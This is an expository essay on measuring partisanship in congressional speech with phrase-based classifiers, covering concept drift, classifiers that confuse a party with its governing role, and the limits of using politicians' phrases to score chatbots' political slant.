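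Real phrases are mostly much less revealing than that, but they add up over a speech. One minute of speech contains about 33 phrases, after Gentzkow and colleagues remove very common words and parliamentary formulas. They describe the resulting probability as the chance of correctly guessing the speaker's party:

| Congress | Chance of a correct guess from one minute of speech |
|---|---|
| 1873–75 | 54% |
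| 1989–90 | 57% |
| 2007–09 | 73% |

For more than a century almost nothing happened, and then the figure rose by 16 points in less than twenty years.

The result depends heavily on the estimation method. Politicians use so many different phrases that most are rare, and a rare phrase can look partisan by chance. If only one person says a phrase in a session, it looks like a perfect sign of that person's party. The obvious method, which puts the observed frequencies straight into the formula, counts these chance patterns as partisanship. Gentzkow and colleagues showed how large this finite-sample bias is by assigning parties to speakers at random. The true value of π is then exactly 0.5, but the obvious method gave figures far above it. With the real party labels, the method implied that speech is no more partisan today than in the past.

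They corrected the bias in two ways. The simpler method was to score each speaker with phrase leanings calculated only from other people's speeches, so that a speaker's own odd expressions no longer counted as evidence about them. Their preferred method uses a lasso penalty to remove most of the chance differences between the parties, and adjusts for characteristics such as a speaker's state and gender. Both methods gave values close to 0.5 when party labels were assigned at random, and both showed the sharp rise in the 1990s.

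In *Revisiting Group Differences in High‐Dimensional Choices*, Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017. Their model provides an independent check because it places speakers without using party labels. In an earlier version, *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (2022), Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün put the peak at around 2010, with a slight decline afterwards. So the rise may have ended some time ago, at least in the Senate.

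### Why an old classifier doesn't benefit

The observer in this definition gets an exact, updated list of phrase frequencies for every session, but a fixed classifier doesn't. The earlier example of politicians who only talk about inheritance tax shows how much their results can differ. If the parties speak equally often, a classifier trained on these politicians is right 60% of the time.

Ten years later, half of all remarks are still about the tax, with the same split between the parties. The other half are about a new health law, which Republicans call "Obamacare" 80% of the time and "Affordable Care Act" 20% of the time, while Democrats do the reverse. A retrained classifier correctly classifies 60% of the remarks on tax and 80% of those on health, or 70% overall. The old classifier still gets 60% of the remarks on tax right but does no better than chance on health, so its overall accuracy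 has fallen to 55% even though the parties have become easier to tell apart.

Classifiers trained on older congressional speech have probably become less accurate, because much of the new partisanship lies in wording they are least likely to have learned. The parties diverged mainly in how they talk about the same topic, and much less in which topics they choose. In the working-paper version of their study, Gentzkow and colleagues looked separately at phrases that nobody in their data had used before 1980 and found them very partisan, and increasingly so. The overall rise in partisanship was still large without these phrases, so they explain only part of it. But the rise was concentrated in a small minority of phrases, and even the phrase at the 99th percentile of partisanship changed relatively little. A classifier's accuracy therefore depends on a short list of expressions, and it falls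 if that list goes out of date.

Some of the turnover was deliberate. The increase began with the 1994 election, when Republicans campaigned on a platform called the Contract with America and the consultant Frank Luntz used focus groups to find wording that appealed to voters. Democrats later tried to copy the approach. The timing fits, but Gentzkow and colleagues can't prove that these efforts caused the increase. They also tracked the phrases in the Contract. Politicians used them most in 1995–96 and less often afterwards, but the phrases that remained in use became even more partisan. A classifier trained in 1995 would still have linked phrases to the right party, but those phrases would have made up less and less of what politicians said.

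*Transfer Topic Labeling with Domain-Specific Knowledge Base* (2018), a study of speeches in the British House of Commons, reports that the usual way to deal with concept drift in political texts is to analyse each period separately. That works well for measuring polarisation, but as a result most published accuracy figures over long periods come from classifiers tested on speech from the same period as their training data. Someone who reads that party is easier to predict than ever could wrongly conclude that a classifier from 2005 now works better too.

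### A second reading from the House

Felag and colleagues took the retraining approach with House of Representatives speeches from 1995 to 2021. For each year, they picked a new set of 3,000 words and short phrases that were both common and used unequally by the parties. They deleted the words "Democrat" and "Republican" from the speeches and then trained four kinds of classifier. All four became better at predicting party over the period.

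The trend Felag and colleagues found agrees with Gentzkow and colleagues' result, but it is weaker evidence. Accuracy can mislead as a measure of polarisation. Peterson and Spirling used it in a similar way to study the House of Commons, and Gentzkow and colleagues point out that this measure showed significant partisanship even in made-up data where speech was unrelated to party. Felag and colleagues describe no such check. They did rule out speaker overlap as the explanation for the rise by merging each member's speeches from the same year and repeating the analysis. Performance still rose, though less steadily.

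Felag and colleagues also thought their results showed signs of concept drift. A single classifier trained on all 27 years did worse than classifiers trained only on speeches about one topic, such as the budget (AUC 0.92) or security (0.73). They took this to mean that political language as a whole had changed a great deal while debate on particular topics had stayed fairly constant. They may be right, but classifying speeches on one topic is also easier, because the classifier doesn't have to handle everything else Congress discusses. They don't report applying the 1995 classifier to the speeches of 2021, which would have been a more direct test.

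## When the parties swap roles

A classifier with an outdated vocabulary mostly drops to near-chance accuracy. One that has learned to recognise the governing party can fall below chance after a change of government, because it may label each party as the other. This can happen within two years of training, while most of the vocabulary is still current.

A party classifier may learn to detect party status instead of party. Party status is whether a party governs or is in opposition or, in the US Congress, whether it holds the majority or minority in a chamber. A party's status usually stays the same while one government lasts, so speeches from that period don't show which of the two explains a difference in language. If the Liberals govern for the whole training period, the classifier learns to treat anything ministers habitually say as a sign that the speaker is a Liberal, and the training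 data contain no speeches by Liberals in opposition to correct the mistake.

### Canada before and after a change of government

Hirst and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell liberals from conservatives in Canada's 36th Parliament, as a starting point for a larger project on ideology, not party status. The speeches ran from September 1997 to May 2000, when Jean Chrétien's Liberal Party governed. The classifiers did best on the oral question period, in which opposition members put mostly hostile questions to ministers, and reached 96.9% accuracy there on the English text.

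The words behind that figure had little to do with ideology. The strongest signs of a Liberal were "hon" and "member", because ministers answer "the hon. member for Halifax West". The third strongest was "we". The strongest signs of a conservative were "prime", from "Prime Minister", and "why". When the researchers removed the 500 most frequent words, accuracy fell only to 92.9%. Some of the remaining words did reflect ideology, such as "housing" for the Liberals and "taxpayer" for the conservatives. But the Liberals also stood out for "congratulate" and "excellent", and the conservatives for "resign", "failed" and "mismanage".

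Hirst and colleagues tested whether the classifiers had learned ideology or party status by examining the 39th Parliament (2006 to 2008), when Stephen Harper's Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. Four of the ten strongest Liberal words from the earlier question periods ("we", "member", "bloc" and "québécois") were now among the ten strongest Conservative words. "Prime", previously a Conservative word, was now the second-strongest Liberal word. The Bloc Québécois was in opposition to both governments, which probably explains why its name was associated with whichever party was in power.

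Annotators for *Who is we?* (2022) identified whom each "we" referred to in German parliamentary debates. Members of the governing parties used it much more often for the government than for their own party, while opposition members used it more often for their party, often to criticise the government. Even a program that only counts words can detect any difference in how often each side says "we".

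Hirst and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other Parliament. These are the results for English speeches with the frequent words left in:

| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates on legislation | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1997–2000 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 1997–2000 | 2006–08 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 2006–08 | 2006–08 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
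| 2006–08 | 1997–2000 | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The classifiers seem to have defaulted to the party that was larger in their training data. The classifier from the Chrétien years was right 43% of the time on the 2006–08 test. Always answering "Liberal" would have scored about 44%, because Liberals made up about 44% of the members in that test. In the other direction, always answering "Conservative" would have scored 34.5%, which is exactly the question-period result. Hirst (2014) later wrote that the classifier from the Chrétien years gave "systematically wrong answers" about the Harper years, but a classifier that is right 97% of the time would score 3%, not 43%, if it reversed all its answers.

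Ageing vocabulary could also cause such a collapse. When a text contains little that a classifier can use, a constant term determines the answer, and that constant tends to favour the larger party in the training data. A test on another Parliament with a Liberal government would have helped separate the two explanations, but Hirst and colleagues don't report one.

### Better evidence that the role matters

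The case for party status therefore rests more on their other experiments. In one, they added the left-wing parties, which were in opposition in both Parliaments, and used the classifier to separate the government from everyone else. In the 36th Parliament, this put the left-wing New Democrats in the same group as the conservative Reform Party. A classifier that relied on ideology should have been much less accurate with such a mixed group, but accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. It fell further in the 39th Parliament, from 88.3% to 78.2%, so the classifier may have relied more on ideology there.

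Another experiment reduced each member's speeches to one number, the share of positive emotional words minus the share of negative ones. Predicting party from this number alone was 81.0% accurate in the question periods of 1997–2000, against a baseline of 60.5%, and 72.2% accurate in those of 2006–08, against 56.8%. But positive words pointed to whichever party was in government, the Liberals in the first Parliament and the Conservatives in the second.

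*Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2010), the extended version of the study, combines the two Parliaments and separately tests members who sat in both and so had been in both roles. Accuracy on their English question-period speeches was 66.9%, barely above the baseline of 64.0%, and in debates it was below the baseline. For members who had sat in only one of the two Parliaments, accuracy was 81.7% against a baseline of 51.9%. The higher accuracy may have little to do with ideology. The governing party had more members in each Parliament, so the Liberals in this group probably came mostly from the first and the Conservatives mostly from the second. A classifier could then do fairly well by recognising each Parliament's topics.

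A little arithmetic shows how one cause can produce either a collapse or a reversal. Let *i* be the amount by which ideological wording moves a party's average score towards the right answer, and *r* the amount by which wording tied to its role does so. While the roles stay the same, the average score is *i* + *r* on the correct side of the boundary. After the parties swap roles, it is *i* − *r*. There are three possible outcomes:

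- If *r* is smaller than *i*, the classifier gets less accurate but still leans the right way.
- If they are about equal, the two parties' scores overlap and the constant term decides, as seems to have happened in Canada.
- If *r* is larger, most answers are wrong. With *i* = 1 and *r* = 1.5, the average score goes from 2.5 to −0.5.

Same-period accuracy depends only on the sum, so even a score of 97% gives no hint of which outcome to expect.

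### A parliament without a government

If roles are the problem, classifiers should rely more on ideology in a parliament that has no governing side. Hirst's group tested this on European Parliament speeches from 2000 to 2010 (Hirst 2013, *Finding positions in parliamentary text*). A support vector machine distinguished left from right with 60% to 77% accuracy, depending on how much text it received at once. It picked the correct party out of five 59% of the time, against a baseline of 39%.

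Many of the words matched the parties' ideologies. "Wages", "poverty" and "privatisation" pointed to the socialist left, "nuclear" and "organic" to the Greens, and "taxes" and "competitiveness" to the centre-right. But the lists also included the parties' own names, which make classification easier but aren't evidence of ideology. The test shows that ideological vocabulary exists in that parliament, but because it mixed all the years together, it doesn't show that a classifier built on that vocabulary would stay valid over time.

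### Reversed answers in the US Senate

Results from the Senate suggest that this problem also affects the US Congress, though Hirst and colleagues speculated that it might be less severe there because party discipline is weaker and the executive is separate from the legislature.

Sapiro-Gheiler's tests on the Senates of 1995 to 2014 also included decision trees. The tree trained on the 1997–98 session was right 85% of the time on that session but only 24% of the time on 2007–08. Always naming the same party would have been right about half the time, because the Senate was almost evenly divided. The tree still separated the parties fairly well but mostly gave them each other's labels, so reversing its answers would have made them right 76% of the time.

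Sapiro-Gheiler counted 42 results below one half for the trees and thought that words tied to power, such as "budget" and "veto", might be the cause. The published table fits that idea closely when the sessions are grouped by which party controlled the Senate. Republicans controlled it in 1995–2000 and 2003–06, and Democrats from 2007. Control changed hands partway through the 2001–02 session. The averages here are calculated from the published results and exclude tests on a tree's own session.

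| Training and test sessions | Pairs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party controlled the Senate | 32 | 77% | 52–89% |
| Different parties controlled it | 40 | 35% | 22–49% |
| One of the two was 2001–02 | 18 | 56% | 43–64% |

All 40 pairs with different majorities are below one half, and all 32 pairs with the same majority are above it. The session in which each party held the majority for part of the time falls in between, as expected if the trees had learned to recognise the majority.

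Distance in time explains much less. The tree trained on 2005–06 was right 81% of the time on the Senate of ten years earlier but 34% of the time on the next one. A change of president doesn't explain the pattern either. George W. Bush was president in both 2005–06 and 2007–08, yet the tree failed on the 2007–08 Senate. Accuracy averaged 82% between the Republican Senates under Bill Clinton and those under Bush, where the presidency had changed parties but the Senate majority had not.

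This explanation is still an inference from a table of accuracies. Sapiro-Gheiler didn't compare the results with Senate control, and left the search for the words that changed party to future work. The data also contain only one lasting change of majority, in January 2007, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The session that began in January 2015, just after the data end, offers a test because Republicans regained the majority then. If the explanation is right, the trees trained on speeches from 1995 to 2006 should be accurate again on that session, whereas they would not recover if their vocabulary were just outdated.

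The choice of method matters a great deal. A decision tree uses only a few tests, so one word tied to the majority can decide the result. A support vector machine adds up evidence from thousands of words, and the one trained on 2005–06 was still right 77% of the time on 2007–08, though it had the problem too. Sapiro-Gheiler's other three methods scored below one half much less often than the tree, and only when the two sessions had different Senate majorities.

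Training the trees on ideology instead of party didn't help. Sapiro-Gheiler also trained them to predict senators' DW-NOMINATE scores, which are calculated from votes, and then inferred each senator's party from the predicted score. The 1997–98 tree classified only 23% of senators correctly in 2007–08. DW-NOMINATE scores match party almost perfectly, so the more conservative senators in 1997–98 were also the ones in the majority. Ideology was therefore as hard to separate from majority status as party had been.

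### Separating role from ideology

A researcher who has speeches from only one government can measure *i* + *r* but not *i* and *r* separately. With speeches from before and after a change of government, the researcher can use the two averages, 2.5 and −0.5, to solve for *i* = 1 and *r* = 1.5, provided that nothing else has changed.

Rheault and Cochrane, in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, used long records of this kind: Canadian debates from 1901 to 2018 and British debates from 1935 to 2014. They trained a neural network to predict each word from the words around it and the speaker's party in that parliament. The network learns a list of numbers for each party, and parties that talk alike get similar lists. For Canada, they also gave the network information on whether the speaker belonged to the cabinet and to the party in power, so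 that the party's numbers would not have to capture how governments talk. They then looked for the main directions in which the parties' lists differed.

The largest difference in both countries was between left and right, and it correlated with experts' ratings of the parties at 0.87 in Canada and 0.91 in Britain. The British model controlled for cabinet membership but not for the party in power, and its second-largest difference was between governing and opposition parties. The Canadian model controlled for both, and its second-largest difference concerned Quebec and the federation. This is what one would expect if the extra control worked, but the two countries differ in many other ways. The article's main results don't include a Canadian model without the controls, which would show how much they helped.

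Another approach is to label role and ideology separately. Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, using speeches from ParlaMint, a collection of debates from 29 national and regional parliaments. One label records whether the speaker's party is on the left or the right, and the other whether it governed at the time. They also replaced party names with a placeholder. Hirst and colleagues had in effect studied power computationally fourteen years earlier, although Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues believed that nobody had.

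The test data for recognising governing parties was meant to include only speakers who appear in the training data in the opposite role, so that a program that had merely learned who belongs to which party would give the wrong answer. This was fully possible only in Austria, Slovenia and Ukraine, where a simple logistic regression had an average F1 of about 55 and random guessing would give 50. In Galicia, Hungary and Poland, no speaker in the data changed roles, and the same method had an average F1 of 77.

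The comparison covers only six parliaments, and in Ukraine the opposition's share of the speeches was much smaller in the test data than in the training data, which probably lowered the score. Still, the gap suggests the reverse of the Canadian mistake, in which a program meant to detect who is in power can succeed by detecting party if one side governs throughout. Labeling party and power separately prevents these mistakes only if the same parties, and preferably the same people, appear both in government and in opposition.

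The task is still hard for more recent programs. *Multilingual Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates* (Çöltekin, Meden and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 competition using ParlaMint speeches, in which the best entries had an average F1 of 0.66 for left against right and 0.70 for government against opposition. The test speakers were chosen differently for the two tasks, so the small gap between the scores means little. But a speaker's role seems to affect a speech about as much as ideology does.

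### What this could do to a chatbot's score

A chatbot's answers can sound like those of a governing party. When someone asks about a new tax, it will usually explain courteously what the tax is for and how it works, much as ministers do in question period. It is less likely to demand to know why the prime minister has failed, as an opposition member might, unless the user asks for a speech like that.

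A classifier that has learned to tell government from opposition could therefore assign such an answer to the party that governed during its training period, whatever the answer's ideology. The Canadian classifier trained on speeches from 1997–2000 would treat the positive tone as a sign of a Liberal, and the one trained on speeches from 2006–08 as a sign of a Conservative. If the chatbot explained a Conservative government's policy today, the older classifier might well score the explanation as Liberal.

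None of these studies applied a classifier to a chatbot's answers, so they don't show how large the effect would be. It would probably be smaller for a classifier built on a list of policy phrases than for one that counts words like "we" and "why". One could test for it by scoring the same answers with two classifiers, one trained on speech from when the left governed and one on speech from when the right did. If each assigned the answers to the party that governed in its training period, the scores would reflect the chatbot's manner of speaking more than its politics.

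## Scoring chatbot text with politicians' phrases

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared the wording of 28 language models with that of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. The comparison produces a phrase-based slant score, which measures whether a text's use of partisan phrases is closer to one party's or the other's. Every chatbot scored closer to the Democrats. How much this shows about chatbots' political slant depends on whether phrases from floor speeches can measure slant in chatbot answers, which are a very different kind of text.

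The method comes from a study of newspapers, and some of its weaknesses were already visible there.

### Newspapers that sound like a party

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) studied why some American newspapers lean left and others right. To measure the slant of 433 papers without reading them, they counted the two- and three-word phrases each party used in the 2005 Congressional Record, then looked for the same phrases in the papers' news coverage. In Congress that year, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post* printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". For the *Washington Times*, which most people see as the more conservative paper, the ratio was 1.3.

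Members of Congress use millions of different phrases, and Gentzkow and Shapiro kept 1,000. They began by dropping phrases that are too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful. Members often say "yield the remainder of my time", for example, especially if they are in the majority, but newspapers almost never print it. Gentzkow and Shapiro then ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-square statistic, which measures how unequally the parties use a phrase:

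χ² = (f_R × g_D − f_D × g_R)² / [(f_R + f_D)(f_R + g_R)(f_D + g_D)(g_R + g_D)]

Here f_R and f_D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats say the phrase, and g_R and g_D are the numbers of times they say any other phrase. (The textbook formula also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but this is the same for every phrase of a given length and doesn't affect the ranking.)

The formula is easier to follow if both parties speak equally often and the phrase is rare. The textbook version is then very close to (f_R − f_D)² / (f_R + f_D), which gives these values:

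- **"Death tax":** (365 − 35)² / 400 ≈ 272
- **"Estate tax":** (46 − 195)² / 241 ≈ 92
- **A phrase that one Republican says once:** 1² / 1 = 1
- **A phrase that Republicans say 10,100 times and Democrats 9,900 times:** 200² / 20,000 = 2

The phrases with high values are common ones that one party uses much more than the other. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have put a phrase that Republicans used once and Democrats never used at the top of the list.

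To turn the phrases into a score, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how each phrase's share of a member's speech changes with the politics of the member's constituency, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote in 2004. If Bush's share is y, the expected share of phrase p is a_p + b_p × y. The slant of newspaper n is then

Σ b_p (f_pn − a_p) / Σ b_p²

where f_pn is the share of phrase p among all the listed phrases in that paper. The result is the Bush vote one would expect in the newspaper's constituency if it were a member of Congress.

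This measure is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with the Bush vote in their constituencies was 0.61, which accounts for 37% of the variation. They concluded that about 63% of the variation between newspapers was probably noise too. The measure's correlation with readers' ratings of newspapers on the website Mondo Times was 0.40, although most papers had only a few ratings and the readers were also judging the opinion pages. That much noise is a bigger problem when measuring the slant of a single paper or chatbot than when looking for patterns across hundreds of newspapers.

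### A list for 2010 to 2022

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published Rozado's report in January 2025. Rozado applied the same chi-square formula to congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022, using only two-word phrases. To remove phrases that people rarely use outside Congress, Rozado kept only those among the 200,000 most common in a sample of *New York Times* articles, with 5,000 from each of those years. Rozado also dropped the 100 most common phrases in the articles, many of which are names such as "New York", and then kept the 1,000 phrases with the highest chi-square values for each party.

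Filtering with a single newspaper is a little risky. If its journalists avoid a phrase because it sounds partisan, the filter may remove a phrase the method needs. If they avoid Republican phrases more often than Democratic ones, weaker phrases will take their place in the Republican half of the list. Rozado reports no test with a different newspaper.

Every such list also reflects the politics of the years it covers. The 2021 phrases in this table come from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the list for their study of Reddit.

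| Speeches from | Phrases Democrats used more | Phrases Republicans used more |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | "Rosa Parks", "nuclear option", "private accounts" | "Saddam Hussein", "oil for food scandal", "Chief Justice Rehnquist" |
| 2010–2022 | "affordable care", "gun violence", "unemployment benefits" | "job creators", "southern border", "balanced budget" |
| 2021 | "American rescue plan", "low vaccination rates", "John Lewis voting" | "covid relief bill", "Afghan security forces", "high gas prices" |

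Rosa Parks and William Rehnquist both died in the autumn of 2005. "Affordable care" comes from the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and Republicans used "job creators" in the following years to argue against higher taxes on top earners.

Rozado's list is less tied to one year's news than the others because it covers thirteen years. Each party also controlled each chamber for part of that time, so wording that depends on who holds the majority should partly cancel out. But pooling the years hides changes within the period. If Democrats say a phrase 300 times and Republicans 100 times in the first half, and the counts reverse in the second half, the totals are 400 each, chi-square is zero, and the phrase doesn't make the list. If one party uses a phrase heavily for three years and then drops it, the phrase may well still make the list, although it is a poor guide to the party's current language.

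### From phrase counts to a single number

Rozado had each model write about 27 policy topics, with 30 prompts per topic, and about 290 public figures, with 15 prompts per person. A typical policy prompt asked how the US could refine its policies on a topic such as immigration. The public figures included presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and foreign leaders. Each model therefore produced 810 texts on policy and 4,350 on people, so about five in six texts were about people.

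Rozado then counted the 2,000 phrases in each model's texts and compared their shares with the shares in each party's speeches. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of shares differ. If phrase j has share p_j in one set and q_j in the other, and m_j is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_j log₂(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ q_j log₂(q_j / m_j)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no phrase in common. The slant score is the difference between two divergences:

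score = JSD(chatbot, Democrats) − JSD(chatbot, Republicans)

A negative score means that the chatbot is closer to the Democrats. Here is an example with invented shares for only four phrases:

| Phrase | Democrats | Republicans | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "health insurance" | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| "gun violence" | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| "southern border" | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| "government spending" | 10% | 40% | 20% |

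The averages of the chatbot's and the Democrats' shares are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. Because the phrases come in pairs with equal shares, each term counts twice:

½ × [0.6 × log₂(0.30/0.35) + 0.4 × log₂(0.20/0.15)] + ½ × [0.8 × log₂(0.40/0.35) + 0.2 × log₂(0.10/0.15)] ≈ 0.035

The same calculation for the Republicans gives 0.125, so the score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09.

The score depends only on the proportions between the listed phrases. A chatbot that uses these four phrases ten times in a million words gets the same score as one that uses them ten thousand times, if the shares are the same. The score therefore shows which party's phrases a chatbot uses more often, but not how partisan its language is overall.

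### Every chatbot on the Democratic side

All 20 conversational models had negative scores. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Grok, all of which are now old. Rozado also tested six base models, which have learned to continue text from the web but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. These leaned the same way, but much less strongly.

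Developers had fine-tuned the other two models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, on politically one-sided text. Because their politics are known, they provide the study's closest thing to a test of the score on chatbot text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. The score put the two models in the right order, but if a model built to be right-wing scores only slightly Republican, a score of zero may not be the political centre.

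Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme of the two models, or that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. People say "health insurance", "domestic violence" and "unemployment benefits" even when they aren't talking about party politics, and they probably have less reason to say "fiscal year", "government spending" or "marine corps". Rozado calls the second explanation speculative because it's hard to establish what counts as everyday language.

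The four-phrase example shows how large the effect could be. A chatbot that uses each phrase 20 times scores zero. If it then answers practical questions about buying health insurance and uses the phrase "health insurance" another 40 times, its score falls to −0.13. That is further towards the Democrats than the chatbot in the table, although those answers aren't political. With 2,000 phrases, one phrase would matter much less, but the effect could be just as large if many of the Democratic phrases are ordinary ones.

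The base models might offer only a partial solution to this problem. They imitate text from the web, so their mild lean could be roughly what ordinary writing scores on this list. In that case, only the chatbots' additional lean would need a political explanation. But base models often ignore the prompt or write incoherently, and Rozado warns that this makes their scores noisy and may make their lean look smaller than it is.

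The prompts could also skew the scores toward one party. Voting rights was one of the policy topics, and "voting rights" is one of the Democratic phrases. A chatbot can hardly answer a question about voting rights without using the term, whatever it recommends. Similarly, a factual profile of a senator will mention the causes the senator is known for, so the choice of public figures affects which phrases appear. Because all the models wrote about the same topics and people, the prompts are a more plausible explanation for the models' shared lean than for the differences between them.

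### How well the phrases work outside Congress

Rozado tested the method on a million articles published by 48 news outlets between 2017 and 2023. He scored each outlet for each year and compared the scores with ratings from AllSides, which places outlets on a five-point scale from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, twice what Gentzkow and Shapiro found with readers' ratings.

That is good evidence that the phrases can tell a left-wing outlet from a right-wing one. It's probably easier to do this with outlets from the whole political spectrum than with ordinary daily newspapers, though, and the same outlet counts up to seven times. The result also has three limits that matter for chatbots:

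- It says nothing about where zero should be. If every outlet's score moved by the same amount towards the Democrats, the correlation would still be 0.80.
- It pools all the years. The phrases might have worked better in 2017 than in 2023, and one overall correlation wouldn't show it. Only 2023 falls outside the years of the speeches, so this isn't much of a test of decay over time either.
- The articles are news, and news is unusually close to Congress.

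Yan and colleagues offer some evidence for that closeness. Among new three-word phrases that appeared both in Congress and on the opinion websites Salon and Townhall, they found that the typical phrase appeared in Congress six days earlier. Journalists report on politicians and quote them, so some of the politicians' vocabulary reaches the news within days. A chatbot learns from a much broader mixture of texts, most of which have nothing to do with Congress.

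Even so, Yan and colleagues' congressional classifier did much worse on articles from those websites than on speeches. They then trained classifiers on the website articles and added congressional speeches to the training data. The speeches never helped, and they made the results worse once at least a tenth of the website articles were available for training. If the classifiers had only lacked examples, the extra speeches should have helped. It seems more likely that sounding like a Townhall columnist is partly different from sounding like a Republican in Congress.

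The loss depended heavily on the topic. Yan and colleagues sorted the texts into 40 topics and trained a classifier on the speeches about each one. The AUC on website articles was 0.82 for the five topics where party was easiest to predict within Congress, including taxes, health insurance, climate change and the Middle East. It was 0.64 for the five hardest, including abortion. If the same is true of chatbots, a phrase-based score may work reasonably well for answers about taxes and poorly for answers about abortion, and an average over 27 topics would not show this difference.

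Their classifiers did far better on press releases. One trained on floor speeches reached an AUC of 0.99 on House members' press releases. But these tests combined all of a member's press releases, and most of the members had probably also given speeches in the training data. The classifier may therefore have benefited from training on the same people's speeches, an advantage it can't have with a chatbot.

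In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (November 2026), Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a much steeper drop. They chose the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases from congressional speeches of 2015 and 2016 and trained a regression model on how often each legislator used them to predict the legislator's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on votes. For legislators outside the training data, the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.85. They also applied the model to 250 television news segments of about 800 words each, which three research assistants had rated from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The correlation with those ratings was 0.225, so the model accounted for about 5% of their variation. On a second set of segments, which other researchers had labelled for an earlier study, the correlation was 0.119.

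The segments could be judged from their words. Dutta and colleagues also tried a method that compares the wording of cable news with that of the more neutral broadcast networks, without using speeches from Congress. Its scores had a correlation of 0.819 with the assistants' ratings on the 224 segments it could score. GPT-4o, instructed to rate the segments, reached 0.92.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.225 can't be attributed to domain shift alone. The broadcasts ran from 2013 to 2025, many of them years away from the speeches, so the model's accuracy may also have decayed with time. The segments also provide less text to score, since five minutes may contain only a few of the 1,000 phrases, while a legislator's score rests on two years of speech.

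The amount of text may also explain how Rozado could find a correlation of 0.80 with a similar method. Suppose the score of one text has a correlation of r with the true slant of its source, and that the errors in different texts are independent. The average score of n texts then has a correlation of

√(n r² / (1 + (n − 1) r²))

If r is 0.225, it takes 33 texts to reach 0.80. Rozado had roughly 3,000 articles for each outlet and year. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different outlets and ratings, but it suggests that the same phrases can be nearly useless for scoring one news segment and quite good for scoring a whole outlet.

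Rozado's chatbot scores are based on more than 5,000 texts per model, so random errors should mostly cancel out here too, but errors in the same direction won't. If chatbots use "health insurance" often because they are answering practical questions, another 5,000 answers will make the score more precise without correcting that error. Validation on news articles can't reveal an error that occurs only in chatbot text.

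### Rebuilding the list on 2021 speeches

Researchers who study Wikipedia and social media have often reused Gentzkow and Shapiro's approach with speeches from 2005. Wang and colleagues' study of Reddit, first released in January 2026, covers comments from 2021 to 2023. They considered the 2005 speeches too old for this, so they built a new phrase list from the 2021 Congressional Record and estimated new weights. The 2005 phrases about Iraq or private accounts would have been little help with arguments about vaccination and pandemic relief.

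The update brought the speeches to within about two years of the comments, but the comments were still short, averaging 34 words. At least half score exactly zero, presumably because most contain none of the phrases. The correlations with seven other classifiers are tiny, though Wang and colleagues call them modest. No classifier accounted for more than 0.1% of the variation in the phrase scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03.

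Some of those classifiers learned from news articles or tweets and may themselves be poor at judging Reddit comments, so the low correlations don't prove that the phrase scores are wrong. As with television segments, averaging over millions of comments can also reveal patterns that no single comment shows. Wang and colleagues sensibly updated the list, but they don't report what the 2005 list would have given on the same comments, so it's unclear how much the update improved the scores.

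One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a Reddit comment containing ChatGPT's suggestions for how Republicans in the House of Representatives could resolve a dispute over who should be Speaker. The suggestions were bland, such as finding a candidate who could unite the party or offering the other side concessions in return for votes. The comment scored +0.053, about one and a half standard deviations to the conservative side of the average. Wang and colleagues don't list the phrases that produced the score, but it's hard to see anything conservative in the advice itself.

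### Sounding like a party without being biased

A text can resemble a party's speeches for reasons unrelated to bias. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's data, the *Chicago Defender*, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its matches came from the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress used much more than Republicans. The newspaper used the phrase to write about its own community. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out of their analysis, but "African Americans" is also on Rozado's list of Democratic phrases, and a chatbot that answers questions about Black history will use it often.

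Sometimes one party's phrase is also the official name. "Obamacare" is officially the Affordable Care Act, and the "death tax" is called the estate tax in US law. Even the *Washington Times* printed "estate tax" more often than "death tax". A writer who wants to be neutral will usually choose the official name, and the score counts that choice as Democratic.

A chatbot could also lay out the arguments for and against a higher minimum wage fairly and still score as Democratic, because "minimum wage" is a Democratic phrase. Another could argue for abolishing the minimum wage in words that no politician uses, and score zero. Calling a chatbot biased requires a standard for what it should have said, such as giving both sides equal space or sticking to what the evidence supports. The speeches of two parties don't provide that standard. The midpoint between them reflects only how the two parties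 talk, and it moves when either party changes its language.

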